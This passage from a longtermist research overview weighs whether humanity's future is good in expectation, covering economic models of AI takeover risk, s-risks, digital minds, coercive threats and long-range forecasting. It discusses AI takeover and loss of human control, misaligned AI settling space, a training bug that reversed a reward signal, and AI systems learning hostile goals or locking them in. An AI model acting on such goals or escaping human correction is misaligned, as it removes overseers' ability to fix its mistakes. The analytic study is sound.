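In their preferred case, with θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept the takeover only if the one-off extinction risk is below 0.28%. This low ceiling depends heavily on where the neutral point lies. Their published figures fit a present consumption level about 47,000 times subsistence. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. Utility can't exceed 2 when θ is 1.5, and at 47,000 times subsistence it is already 1.99. Growth can therefore add almost no utility, so almost no risk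 is worth taking for it. If the neutral point came from the value of a statistical life, as in Jones's model, it would be a sixteenth of present consumption and the ceiling would be about 16%. If the neutral point were half of present consumption, the ceiling would be about 49%.

At a 3% discount rate, everything after the first century carries only 5% of the weight, so ending the calculation after 100 years moves the ceiling only from 0.28% to 0.29%. Later years would have to be about 19 times as bad as the present is good to cancel out the first century. At 0.2%, the lowest rate considered, later years carry 82% of the weight, and being about a fifth as bad as the present is good would be enough. With no discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value in the model, and by the same arithmetic an endless bad future would be infinitely bad. The 0.28% figure therefore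 depends mostly on the next hundred years being good. Doubts about the long-term future have little effect on it only because discounting gives that future so little weight, and people who hold the total view usually reject this kind of discounting.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI takeover were unavoidable. They use log utility for this, which makes extinction a relatively smaller loss. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever if there were a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and another 1% chance 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner link these odds to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger. But the odds assume that a takeover happens, and they themselves describe LeCun as thinking that very unlikely.

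The lowest payment they calculate is about 12% of consumption. It would be about 7% with the neutral point that Jones's method gives for log utility, and about 1% if the average life today were only just neutral.

### What other models of 2026 assign to survival

Leaving out the constant can make extinction rank above survival. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), investors buy AI stocks as insurance against AI taking their income. The paper's utility function has no constant and γ is above 1, so every living person has negative utility, while extinction has a utility of zero. Extinction is therefore better than any life in the part of the paper where households can block AI development. An automated loop of AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and the generated text describes this ranking as conservative because it makes households less inclined to block AI. In the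 preface, which he wrote himself, Chen says that consumption in extinction is better left undefined, and that the proposition about blocking holds only if extinction risk is removed. The stock prices don't depend on this ranking, because stocks pay nothing in a world without people.

Other recent models avoid putting a number on survival. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, meaning permanent loss of human control over AI, subject to caps on how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. In one scenario, moving computing power early from customers to safety research cuts that probability from 75% to 51%. Gan only needs to assume that a lower probability is better, without saying how bad the catastrophe would be. That is enough to choose between safety policies within a fixed budget,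 but not to decide how large the budget should be.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or hold back while exposed to a common disaster. Their choice depends partly on what they stand to earn, and when these payoffs are high, holding back is the only equilibrium. The model does not include whether the future is good for anyone else.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a general formula for expected loss and states that the formula assigns no agreed value to humanity's future. But the paper defines loss as non-negative, which already excludes the possibility that a catastrophe prevents something worse.

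### Animals, digital minds and bad lives

All the utility functions above count only human consumption, so they leave out animals. This omission matters even if only the present is counted. Another commenter on Lewis's estimate points to tens of billions of farmed animals and between 10^13 and 10^22 wild ones. If their lives are bad on average, a catastrophe that killed them along with humanity could do more good than harm once animals are counted. Lewis replied that humans may reduce the number of wild animals by taking over their habitat, so if only humans died out, there could be another 100 million years of wildlife. He conceded that even the sign of such estimates is fragile.

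The models also leave out digital minds, even though AI performs most of the labor in the high-growth scenarios. Growiec and Prettner treat software as an input to production, like machinery. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) cites philosophical work that treats the moral status of advanced AI as an open question. A blog post that extends the 2023 model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers an AI that increases the population, perhaps by creating digital minds. Population growth of 1% a year would then fully offset an extinction risk of 1% a year. The offset is complete only if the new minds have lives as good as those of the humans at risk, and a constant fitted to American attitudes to risk is not evidence that they would.

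These models also leave out people with bad lives, because their objectives don't specify what makes a life bad. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related objection, that a social objective stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of what makes a life good unspecified. Growiec and Prettner list suffering in a dystopia under AI rule among the possible side effects of growth, but they model it as a higher chance of extinction, so it can lower utility only to zero. In Jones's model with γ at 2, anyone who consumes $40,000 a year has a utility of 6, including someone in constant pain.

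## The case that the future is good in expectation

Most published estimates of the value of survival assume that future lives will be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for this assumption. They first imagine humans and animals like today's spreading into space, and find it unclear whether that future would be good overall. Their more general argument is that the agents in charge of the future will be powerful enough to get much of what they want. Some will want other beings to be happy, many won't care, and very few will want others to suffer. So when these agents deliberately affect others' welfare, they will mostly improve it.

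This covers only the effects an agent intends. Actions also have side effects on beings the agent didn't think or care about. These side effects could be bad, and could reach far more beings than the intended effects do.

### What future agents will want

The argument focuses on futures where a civilisation from Earth spreads to other star systems, since these would hold nearly all future beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include cases where humans lose control of an AI that then settles space. The "future agents" may therefore be our biological descendants, digital people or a misaligned AI.

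Technology makes it easier for people to get what they want, whether that is kind or cruel. Someone who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying the person home, but armies can also destroy cities. Space travel would let people do far more good or harm, so how good the future is depends heavily on what they want.

Preferences are self-regarding if they depend on how the agent expects to be affected, and other-regarding if they would remain even if the agent felt no effect. Other-regarding preferences aren't always kind. A soldier who wants the enemy dead out of hatred has one, whereas a soldier who wants them dead so he can take their land has a self-regarding preference. Other-regarding preferences matter most for beings with no power, because they can't bargain for better treatment.

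Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these preferences with the ones we would hold after ideal reflection, with more time, knowledge and intelligence than we have now. Future agents' preferences could be parallel to ours, meaning that the agents value what we would value. They could be orthogonal, meaning that the agents care about things we consider neutral and are neutral about what we care about. Or they could be anti-parallel, meaning that the agents value exactly what we disvalue.

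Future agents who care about moral reflection will probably be better at it than we are. They may be more intelligent, they will have more philosophy to draw on, and they might have machines that let them feel what another being feels. That should push their values towards the ones we would reach through reflection ourselves. If they don't reflect, or their values drift, or a misaligned AI takes over, their preferences will most likely be orthogonal to ours, because very few of the vast number of possible preferences are the exact reverse of ours. For example, an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would share none of our values, but it would have no particular dislike of happy lives.

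That reasoning suits an AI with arbitrary goals better than it suits people. Human hatred and vengefulness already concern other people's welfare, and they arose from human history rather than at random. For agents like us, the case has to rest on what people are like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people would prefer others to be happy, all else equal, while far fewer want suffering in general. Societies ban hurting others but not helping them, and cruelty and violence have declined over history. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance is hard to quantify.

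In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill makes a similar argument based on people's motives. People sometimes do something simply because it is good, but rarely simply because it is bad. Even the worst atrocities were typically a means to some other end or a side effect, and sadists may partly be after power or status. He infers that the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, is much more likely than the worst, and that this is some reason to think the future has positive expected value.

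Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that motives are lopsided in this way but reject the inference, because a moderately bad future might be more likely than either extreme. Suppose the future has a 1% chance of being worth +100, a 0.01% chance of being worth −100, a 60% chance of being worth −5, and a value of 0 otherwise. The best future is then a hundred times as likely as the worst, yet the expected value is about −2. The things people do for their own sake mainly determine how likely the extremes are, while futures in between depend much more on side effects.

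### Whether concern for others would last

Natural selection might eliminate altruism before it can affect the long-term future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that altruism evolved as a shortcut because our ancestors couldn't work out when helping someone would spread their own genes, but in small groups of relatives it often did. Agents who can plan precisely could help only when it benefits them, and might out-compete those who value helping for its own sake.

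Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, replies that competition selects for patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it instead of to win quick victories. This process has been held back because humans pass on their values to their children very unreliably, but machines could copy their values exactly. Those who cared about the long run would eventually have the most influence. He expects their preferences to be fairly altruistic. He guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of those preferences would be worse than one shaped by his own values, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not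 by 1,000.

The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, argues that altruists also wouldn't lose much ground in a race to settle space. A self-copying spacecraft has to carry so much equipment and information that an instruction to create good lives on arrival adds almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Altruists could expand about as fast as anyone else and start producing welfare later.

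But patient people don't necessarily have good values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious and political fanatics care about the long term too. He models a population in which people with good long-term values start at 1% and spread 50% faster each year than the short-sighted majority. After ten years they make up 60% of the population. He then adds a group of fanatics that starts at 0.2% and spreads 20% faster than the people with good values. In this version, the people with good values peak at just over 20% and then decline while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford doesn't expect any fanatical group to stay ahead forever, but he sees no good reason to expect well-meaning people to stay ahead either.

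This is a bigger problem for Christiano than for Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whose argument requires only that few agents want suffering for its own sake. A regime devoted to national glory would mostly have orthogonal preferences, but one that wanted to punish heretics forever would not, and nothing in Crawford's model makes the first kind of regime spread faster than the second.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also discuss an objection from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. He argues that humane values have only mild control over the present, so it would be surprising if they had much more over the far future. They reply that future generations might coordinate to stop selection from eroding their values, and conclude that concern for others could end up anywhere from nonexistent to greater than it is today. Mild control might still be enough for the future to go well if a little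 deliberate effort does a lot of good.

### Sentient tools and minds built to be happy

Agents with power will probably do well, because they will look after themselves and they gain more from cooperating than from fighting. A civilisation that has avoided extinction long enough to reach other stars is also likely to be good at coordination.

Beings without power could far outnumber those with it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the powerless beings sentient "tools", and their examples include livestock, insects released to make planets habitable, robots that can feel, and minds simulated for science or entertainment. If their owners don't care about them, their welfare will be a side effect of how they are used.

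Animals' pain could well outweigh their pleasure. Animals escape from pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so pain may have to be more intense to teach an equally strong lesson. A single injury can also stop an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. And boredom cuts pleasure short, which stops animals from eating forever, but pain needs less of a limit. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy any of these features, so nobody knows whether a digital worker would be happy or miserable by default. If happy workers were about as productive as miserable ones, even a slight preference for happy workers would be enough for designers to choose them. If suffering improved performance, removing it would reduce productivity, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that designers could remove most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

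Agents who care about welfare could build minds whose only purpose is to be as happy as possible. Sadists, or blackmailers who wanted something from altruists, could build minds to be as miserable as possible. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the usual names for the two kinds of mind, hedonium and dolorium, to a 2012 essay by Shulman. Such minds might produce far more feeling from the same resources than minds built for work. In humans, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that goes into conscious experience, and only a fraction of conscious experience is very intense.

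Christiano suspects that altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, partly because people have no self-interested reason to create large populations or to make sure those populations are happy.

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that a unit of resources produces +1 when someone spends it on minds built to be happy, −1 when someone spends it on minds built to be miserable, and −*s* on average when someone spends it on anything else. The average includes all the resources that go into engines, buildings and computers that feel nothing. Then

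total welfare = (share spent on happiness) − (share spent on misery) − *s* × (remaining share).

| Share spent on happiness | Share spent on misery | *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 | +0.008 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 | +0.001 |

The shares are invented, but they show that the ratio of kindness to cruelty, which is ten to one in every row, isn't enough to determine whether the total is positive. With 1% of resources going to happiness, the total is positive only if *s* is below about 0.009, so a unit spent on happy minds has to do at least 110 times as much good as the average unit spent on other things does harm. That is quite possible if most of the economy is unconscious machinery, but much less likely if it runs on miserable workers. The figure for the brain's energy use accounts for only a factor of five, and the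 rest of the advantage is speculation about minds that nobody has built.

The calculation also assumes that happiness and misery take the same resources to produce. Shulman's essay defends this as the natural default, by symmetry. Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what a unit of either would be, and compares the question to asking whether fear or pride takes more energy. He adds that even if both took the same resources to run, hardware for producing pain might be easier to build. With the shares in the table, and ignoring side effects, misery would have to take a tenth of the resources that happiness does to cancel out the deliberate happiness, so the optimist can accept some difference. But there is no total to calculate if pleasure and pain have no common unit.

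### Harm that nobody intends

Side effects are the weakest part of the optimistic argument, because they could make the future bad even if hardly anyone was cruel. Persson and Savulescu think side effects will tend to be harmful, since it is much easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd, but hardly anyone could save that many people. Bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People have invented weapons that could kill billions, but nothing that could do as much good. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often harm others for benefits smaller than the harm, or by mistake.

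Much of this harm, however, is destruction. A war that kills most of humanity is a terrible loss, but it mainly brings the value of the future closer to zero. The total becomes hugely negative only if vast numbers of suffering beings stay alive for generations, which usually requires someone to feed, house or power them. Persson and Savulescu describe survivors of a catastrophe whose lives are barely worth living and who keep fighting over scarce resources, but it is less clear why such a society would grow large enough to dominate the long-term future.

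Factory farming is a harder case for optimists because people do pay to keep the suffering going. Farmers confine animals to produce the cheap meat their customers want, and the suffering is a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves judge that factory farming harms animals more than it benefits people, and that slavery harmed slaves more than it benefited others. Most people around the world say they care about farm animals, although indirect questioning suggests they may care much less than they say. Powerful tools and ordinary self-interest have therefore produced an enormous amount of suffering despite some sympathy for the victims.

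*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* gives the optimists' most direct answer, that humans are generally "not evil, just lazy". People tolerate suffering when it saves them effort, but the most efficient ways of solving problems don't seem to involve suffering. Better technology should therefore replace the methods that cause it. Technology should also make suffering easier to avoid, and people will usually make a small effort to avoid it. Meat is a good example. An animal uses energy to move, breathe and grow bones, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect plant-based or lab-grown meat to become more efficient than raising animals. Factory farming would then be a temporary stage in which people could confine billions of animals but couldn't yet replace them.

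This is a reasonable account of how factory farming might end, but a weaker reason to think nothing similar will replace it. Animals are a wasteful way to make meat, but minds that can feel might turn out to be the cheapest way to do work that needs judgement. Technology has also made things worse, since modern methods allowed farmers to keep so many animals so cheaply. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that neither cheaper substitutes nor growing concern for animals is certain to end factory farming.

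The last step of the argument, from less net suffering to a good future, also has a gap. A future with very little suffering and no happiness would still be slightly bad. The deliberately created happiness in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument can fill this gap. In the calculation above, technology reduces *s*, and benevolence adds happiness that can exceed it. The optimist needs both, because with *s* at 0.1, even a civilisation that spent a tenth of its resources on happiness would only just break even.

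Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that political and economic systems often give most weight to the interests of the powerful and produce results that don't match people's preferences, but they expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements. If they are wrong about this, the future could turn out as if indifferent agents had shaped it, even if most of the people in it were kind.

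### How much the argument supports

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of a future in which humanity's descendants settle space seems positive on the "majority, but not overwhelming majority" of welfarist views, those on which welfare is what matters. It would be negative only on relatively strongly suffering-focused views. They expect the total welfare of powerful agents to be positive, but say only that the total for powerless beings "may" be. In their article's title, they further claim that reducing extinction risk is good, which also depends on what other civilisations might do and on the wider benefits of reducing risk.

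The future can be good in expectation even if most possible futures are not good. Proponents think the fairly good futures contain more value than the fairly bad ones contain disvalue, because agents in the good futures put many resources into what we would value, while hardly anyone in the bad ones is trying to produce what we would hate. If one future in five is worth +10 and the other four are worth −1 each, the expected value is +1.2. If the good future is worth only +3, the expected value is −0.2.

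MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing is a reason to doubt that larger number. He thinks a flourishing future is a narrow target that future people probably won't aim at accurately. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how they might still reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best feasible ones. Most people might come to hold the right moral view and act on it, or a minority might hold it and get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. If neither happens, the future could still be much better than nothing, but the good futures would be less valuable than optimists hope and would make up for fewer of the bad ones.

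Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people with unusual values have less reason to accept the argument, because it assumes that other people's values, after reflection, will overlap with one's own. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might agree that future agents will be wise, powerful and mostly kind, but could still think it would be better if they never settled space, because among so many lives some would almost certainly be terrible.

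## The case that suffering may outweigh wellbeing

Someone can expect the long-term future to be bad based on predictions alone, without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. Pessimists expect that most future beings will have no say in how others treat them, and that many of these beings will be able to suffer, either because suffering makes them more useful or because nobody takes the trouble to design it out. They also expect some powerful agents to create suffering deliberately, more often to extract something from others than out of cruelty. They think very good lives will be rare because such lives need many things to go right at once.

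These predictions affect the calculation that tested the optimistic case, in which total welfare was the share of resources devoted to happiness, minus the share devoted to misery, minus *s* times the share used for everything else. Suffering among powerless minds raises *s*, and threats raise the share devoted to misery. If good lives are hard to make, the resources devoted to happiness also achieve less. Even without widespread torture, a modest amount of neglected suffering would therefore make total welfare negative if the economy put little into making anyone happy.

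### Astronomical suffering

S-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, are the extreme version of this worry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that discussions of humanity's future tend to consider only extinction and utopia, although survival can also lead to such suffering.

Definitions of s-risk differ in how much suffering they require. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering* requires intense suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* focuses on suffering that is large relative to the long-term future as a whole. A civilisation spread across a galaxy could contain far more suffering than all of Earth's history and still have a thousand happy lives for every miserable one. That would be an s-risk by the first definition,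 but if happiness and suffering count equally, the total would be positive. Evidence that s-risks are likely therefore doesn't by itself show that the future will be bad overall.

A well-known pessimistic estimate has the same gap. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a probability of about 70% that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering, and grants in a footnote that settlement would plausibly increase happiness too. One of his main reasons is that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more computation. Unless that computation involved extremely little suffering per unit, total suffering would rise. This is a good argument that suffering would increase, but the extra energy could also multiply happiness,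 so the argument doesn't settle whether suffering would outweigh happiness.

### Minds without power

Many s-risks would be side effects of something people want. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares them to slavery, in which slaveholders mostly wanted labour and tolerated the suffering because they gave their victims little moral weight. Digital workers in an interstellar economy could be treated the same way. Jacy (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that beings who can be harmed may be unable to protect themselves. Others could copy a digital mind, tamper with it, or run it inside another mind where nobody would notice.

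Some of these minds might exist only to provide information. A civilisation that expected to meet aliens might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to predict what the aliens would be like. If the simulations were detailed enough, they could contain generations of animals that really suffered, and removing the suffering might make the results less accurate. Tomasik adds that AI systems might plan for war by simulating huge numbers of battles in detail. He also worries about "suffering subroutines", small learning programs inside a larger AI system that resemble the brain's pain circuits closely enough to suffer. The system might run enormous numbers of them if they worked well.

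Settlers might also spread wild animals to other planets. *Animals and Longtermism* cites this danger, among others, in rejecting the idea that longtermism is only about humans and their descendants. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife would, in expectation, add as much wildlife as Earth has now. But the same arithmetic applies to a one-in-a-million chance of a million planets full of happy animals, so it supports pessimism only if planets full of suffering animals are more likely. Tomasik himself thinks that making planets habitable may not matter much, because it would take thousands of years, and digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, should arrive much sooner.

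The best reply to these arguments is that designed minds don't have to inherit the pain that evolution gave animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that if it is very easy to design digital workers that don't suffer, an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default. If it is difficult, some owners won't make the effort. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether suffering helps a mind do its job.

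Since writing *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West has become more concerned that suffering might be useful. In a comment on Jacy's essay, he calls this his biggest change of mind. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, might work most efficiently if a shortage of paperclips made it very sad. If distress makes workers try harder, the laziness he once counted on to reduce suffering will add to it instead. But designers only need the behaviour that distress produces, such as persistence or avoiding damage, and nobody has shown that this behaviour requires the feeling.

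If preventing suffering required resources, the powerful would have to be willing to give them up. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that growing much richer won't make people spend a much larger share on others. In the calculation above, 6% would be a lot, because it would outweigh an *s* of up to about 0.06 if all of it went to creating happiness and none to misery. But most philanthropy today goes to other things, and very little goes to beings as unfamiliar as digital minds would be.

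Moral progress may not be enough either. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that growing compassion would stop humans from creating any large new source of suffering, but the rise of factory farming would have proved them wrong.

### Suffering as a threat

Few agents want others to suffer, but many could gain by threatening to make them suffer. A commenter on Jacy's essay argues that this makes coercion a bigger danger than sadism. In Jacy's example, one agent threatens to torture many simulated copies of another unless it hands over some of its resources in space. Such threats work only on agents who care about the suffering, which makes compassionate agents easier to exploit. The threatened suffering may also have to be large, because a target that could create 100 units of happiness with its resources has no reason to give them up to prevent 10 units of misery.

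Commitments could prevent many of these threats. If an agent binds itself never to give in, and others know this, they gain nothing by threatening it. Norms against interfering with others could have a similar effect. Threats that succeed don't have to be carried out. If agents threatened to cause 100 units of misery each time but carried out only one threat in a hundred, the average threat would cause one unit.

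Commitments can also cause suffering that both sides would have preferred to avoid. This could occur if one agent binds itself to carry out a threat no matter what, and its target has already committed to refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the known causes of war between rational opponents to apply to advanced AI systems too. Intelligence alone wouldn't remove the danger, because each side still has to know what the other has committed to. Nobody knows how often such clashes would happen.

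Some agents might also cause suffering for its own sake. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a dictator with stable control over advanced technology could act on that belief for a very long time. Psychologists have found that sadistic people tend to be manipulative, which may make them unusually good at gaining power.

An AI could even end up trying to increase suffering by accident. This is unlikely if its goal is random, but a small error could cause it in an AI that developers train to care about suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a "near miss" and gives a harmless real example. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. People can easily spot that mistake in a text generator, but they might not be able to correct it in an AI that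 already controlled the future.

The same guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. This weakens the pessimist's case considerably if happiness and suffering count equally. If one in a hundred of the futures in which humanity survives is a catastrophe of this kind, it has to be 99 times as bad as the others are good on average to cancel them out. That could happen if the ordinary futures were only slightly good and most resources in the terrible one went into producing misery. But a pessimist who relies on rare disasters has to argue for both how likely they are and how bad they would be.

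### What competition selects for

The optimistic argument depends on future agents getting much of what they want, which competition could prevent. Tomasik describes a scenario from Bostrom in which agents who spend nothing on fun, leisure or relationships out-compete those who do. Bostrom suggests that only a "singleton", a single agent or government able to control evolution, could stop this. Even a singleton might not be safe, because fear of alien rivals could push it to build more powerful successors before checking their goals. Forethought likewise warns that evolutionary forces that nobody chose might shape the future, even if nearly everyone held the same moral view.

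Competition favours whatever spreads, so it favours happiness or misery only when they help something spread. A culture that wanted as much life as possible, whatever its quality, would probably settle more places than one that went only where it could ensure good lives. The result would be a great many beings whose welfare nobody had planned, which is bad if lives are bad by default, as the lives of many animals may be. Employers would probably copy and edit the most productive digital minds, which could be content or desperate.

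Selection can also produce hostility. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training might favour AI systems that want to harm others, much as evolution produced malevolent traits in people. It also suggests that AI systems might learn vengefulness from human writing. An AI that could keep its goals fixed might end selection. Whether that would be an improvement depends on its goals at that point, because later generations could not correct a mistake in them.

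### Many conditions for value, few for disvalue

Another possible asymmetry Jacy lists is that suffering may be simple and great value complicated. To create an excellent future, people might have to be right about which beings matter, what makes a life go well, how to divide up space, and much else. One serious mistake could lose most of the value. An example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that a very bad world has fewer requirements than a very good one. A world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, whereas a world containing only intense pain is terrible.

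Suppose an excellent future worth +1 needs ten independent things to go right, each with a probability of 80%. The chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If every other future is slightly bad, at −0.2, the expected value is about −0.07. If every other future is at −0.1, the expected value is about +0.02. The break-even value is about −0.12, so fairly mild failures would be enough to make the future negative in expectation.

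The result depends on two assumptions that an optimist can reject. The first is that the ten things succeed or fail independently. A wise and careful civilisation would probably get many of them right together, and if they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of an excellent future would be 80%. As Forethought observes, people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. The second assumption is that the failures are worse than nothing. A future that gets digital minds right but has too little variety might lose most of its possible value and still be pleasant for everyone in it. Complexity reduces how much good futures contribute, but it doesn't explain why flawed futures would contain suffering. The argument is also weaker for someone who thinks that simple pleasures fully offset simple pains, because flawed futures could contain plenty of both.

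### Adding up the arguments

Jacy tries to weigh these considerations together. He lists 23 arguments about human survival and expansion into space, of which six support a positive expected value, six support a negative one, and eleven could go either way. He gives each argument a positive score if he thinks it favours a good future and a negative score if he thinks it favours a bad one. When the same evidence supports two arguments, he divides its score between them. For example, if a war scores −8 in total, −6 might count towards the argument about humanity's record of harm and −2 towards the one about harmful intentions.

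His own scores add up to −7. He also converts them to powers of two, so that 1 becomes 2 and 10 becomes 1,024, on the assumption that each extra point means an argument is twice as strong. The total is then −410. When he combines his own or other people's scores using various methods, the result is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the answer varies between calculations, not how likely the future is to be bad.

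The choice of method can easily reverse the answer. Five arguments scored at +3 and one at −10 add up to +5, but if each score is converted to a power of two before adding, the total is 40 − 1,024 = −984. The scores also have no fixed unit. If each point doubled the odds of a negative future, starting from even odds, a score of −7 would mean odds of 128 to 1. If it took ten points to double them, the odds would be about 1.6 to 1. Neither figure would measure how bad the future was likely to be.

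People's scores also vary widely. The average at a meetup where Jacy presented the work was around −10, but a commenter who corrected for what he saw as double counting got much more optimistic results, and another commenter's view came out close to zero. Jacy gives how easily the sign flips as one reason he concludes only that the expected value is not highly positive, and he tells readers to be very skeptical of such estimates. His list is useful for finding where two people disagree, but it can't settle who is right, because the scores are intuitions, some of them about moral questions or what would happen without humans.

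Another set of subjective estimates is more favourable to survival. In 2022, five people with little background in the subject looked for objections to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion, then gave their own probabilities that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Three said 85%, 55% (assuming classical utilitarianism) and 50%. A fourth gave 95% for reducing extinction risk from AI and 75% for reducing it from other causes.

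The fifth put the chance that lowering extinction risk would be good at only 30% if nothing else changed, but at 75% for real efforts to lower it, mainly because work on AI alignment would also reduce s-risks. If those two judgements are independent, there is a 52.5% chance (0.7 × 0.75) that preventing something like an asteroid strike is bad while preventing misaligned AI is good. The 30% partly reflects this person's view that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering, so it isn't purely a prediction about the future.

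Five beginners' opinions are weak evidence, but after a month of looking for objections, none of them was below 50% on real efforts to prevent extinction. The fourth person's optimism rests on a version of MacAskill's argument that people are much more likely to build an AI that maximises what is good than one that maximises what is bad. This is a good response to fears about sadism, but it is less reassuring about threats and near misses, which could lead an AI to produce suffering very efficiently even if nobody wanted to build such a system.

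## The view that good and bad futures are equally likely

Someone unconvinced by both the optimists and the pessimists might conclude that nobody can predict how good the distant future will be. Nicholas Kruus defends a version of this view in *Axiological Cluelessness*. He thinks it plausible that people are entirely ignorant about the value of the world thousands or millions of years from now. If so, they should assign the same probability to a good future and an equally bad one, a position known as symmetric ignorance. The two possibilities then cancel out, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero, just as a fair coin flip to win or lose a billion dollars is worth nothing on average.

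Reducing extinction risk would then be valuable mainly because it protects people already alive. Kruus is more confident of a weaker claim, that people should adjust their calculations to allow for how little they know about the distant future.

### The forecasting record

Kruus grants that life and morals have been improving, but he doubts that either trend is strong evidence about the very distant future. Economic forecasts become untrustworthy within about ten years, and some demographers advise against forecasting population more than 30 years ahead. Even superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, make about twice as much error a year before an event as just before it. He infers from this that their accuracy would fall to chance within a century, while longtermist estimates cover 100 million years or more.

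He also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict future knowledge because anyone who could would already have it. This rules out predicting particular discoveries, but broad outcomes may still be predictable. For example, a beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

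There is less evidence on long-range forecasts than Kruus suggests. He relies on Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the original study had no data on whether forecasting beyond that range was futile. They scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, against what had happened up to 25 years later.

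Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every event that happened got a higher probability than every event that didn't. Specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons scored 0.97, and generalists' scored 0.89. On average, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a more than 70% chance of having nuclear weapons and Japan about 5%, but they also gave Iran 52%. Forecasts about borders scored 0.75.

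These results come from small samples and from topics chosen because they change slowly, and 25 years is very short compared with a million. Still, they show that accuracy fades at different rates for different subjects, so Kruus can't safely extend the superforecasters' one-year decline to every question about the next century. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because many were too vague to score. The record is therefore evidence that nobody has demonstrated skill over very long periods, but weaker evidence that such skill is impossible.

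Better forecasters might eventually settle the matter, and Kruus accepts that AI could become one, but he replies that nobody knows what such forecasts would show until they exist. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because in its simulations more capable language models forecast better at short range but worse at long range. They raised their highest estimates to follow a trend, and were far off when the trend broke.

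### From ignorance to even odds

Good and bad futures need not be equally likely, even if long-range forecasts are useless. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a mathematical paper about data that change over time, shows that when little is predictable, the best forecast is close to the baseline, meaning how often an outcome occurs in general. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Cairo on a particular day ten years from now, but the probability is well below 50% because Cairo is dry. For the long-term future, the baseline would be the share of civilisations like ours that turn out well, but nobody has observed how any such civilisation turns out.

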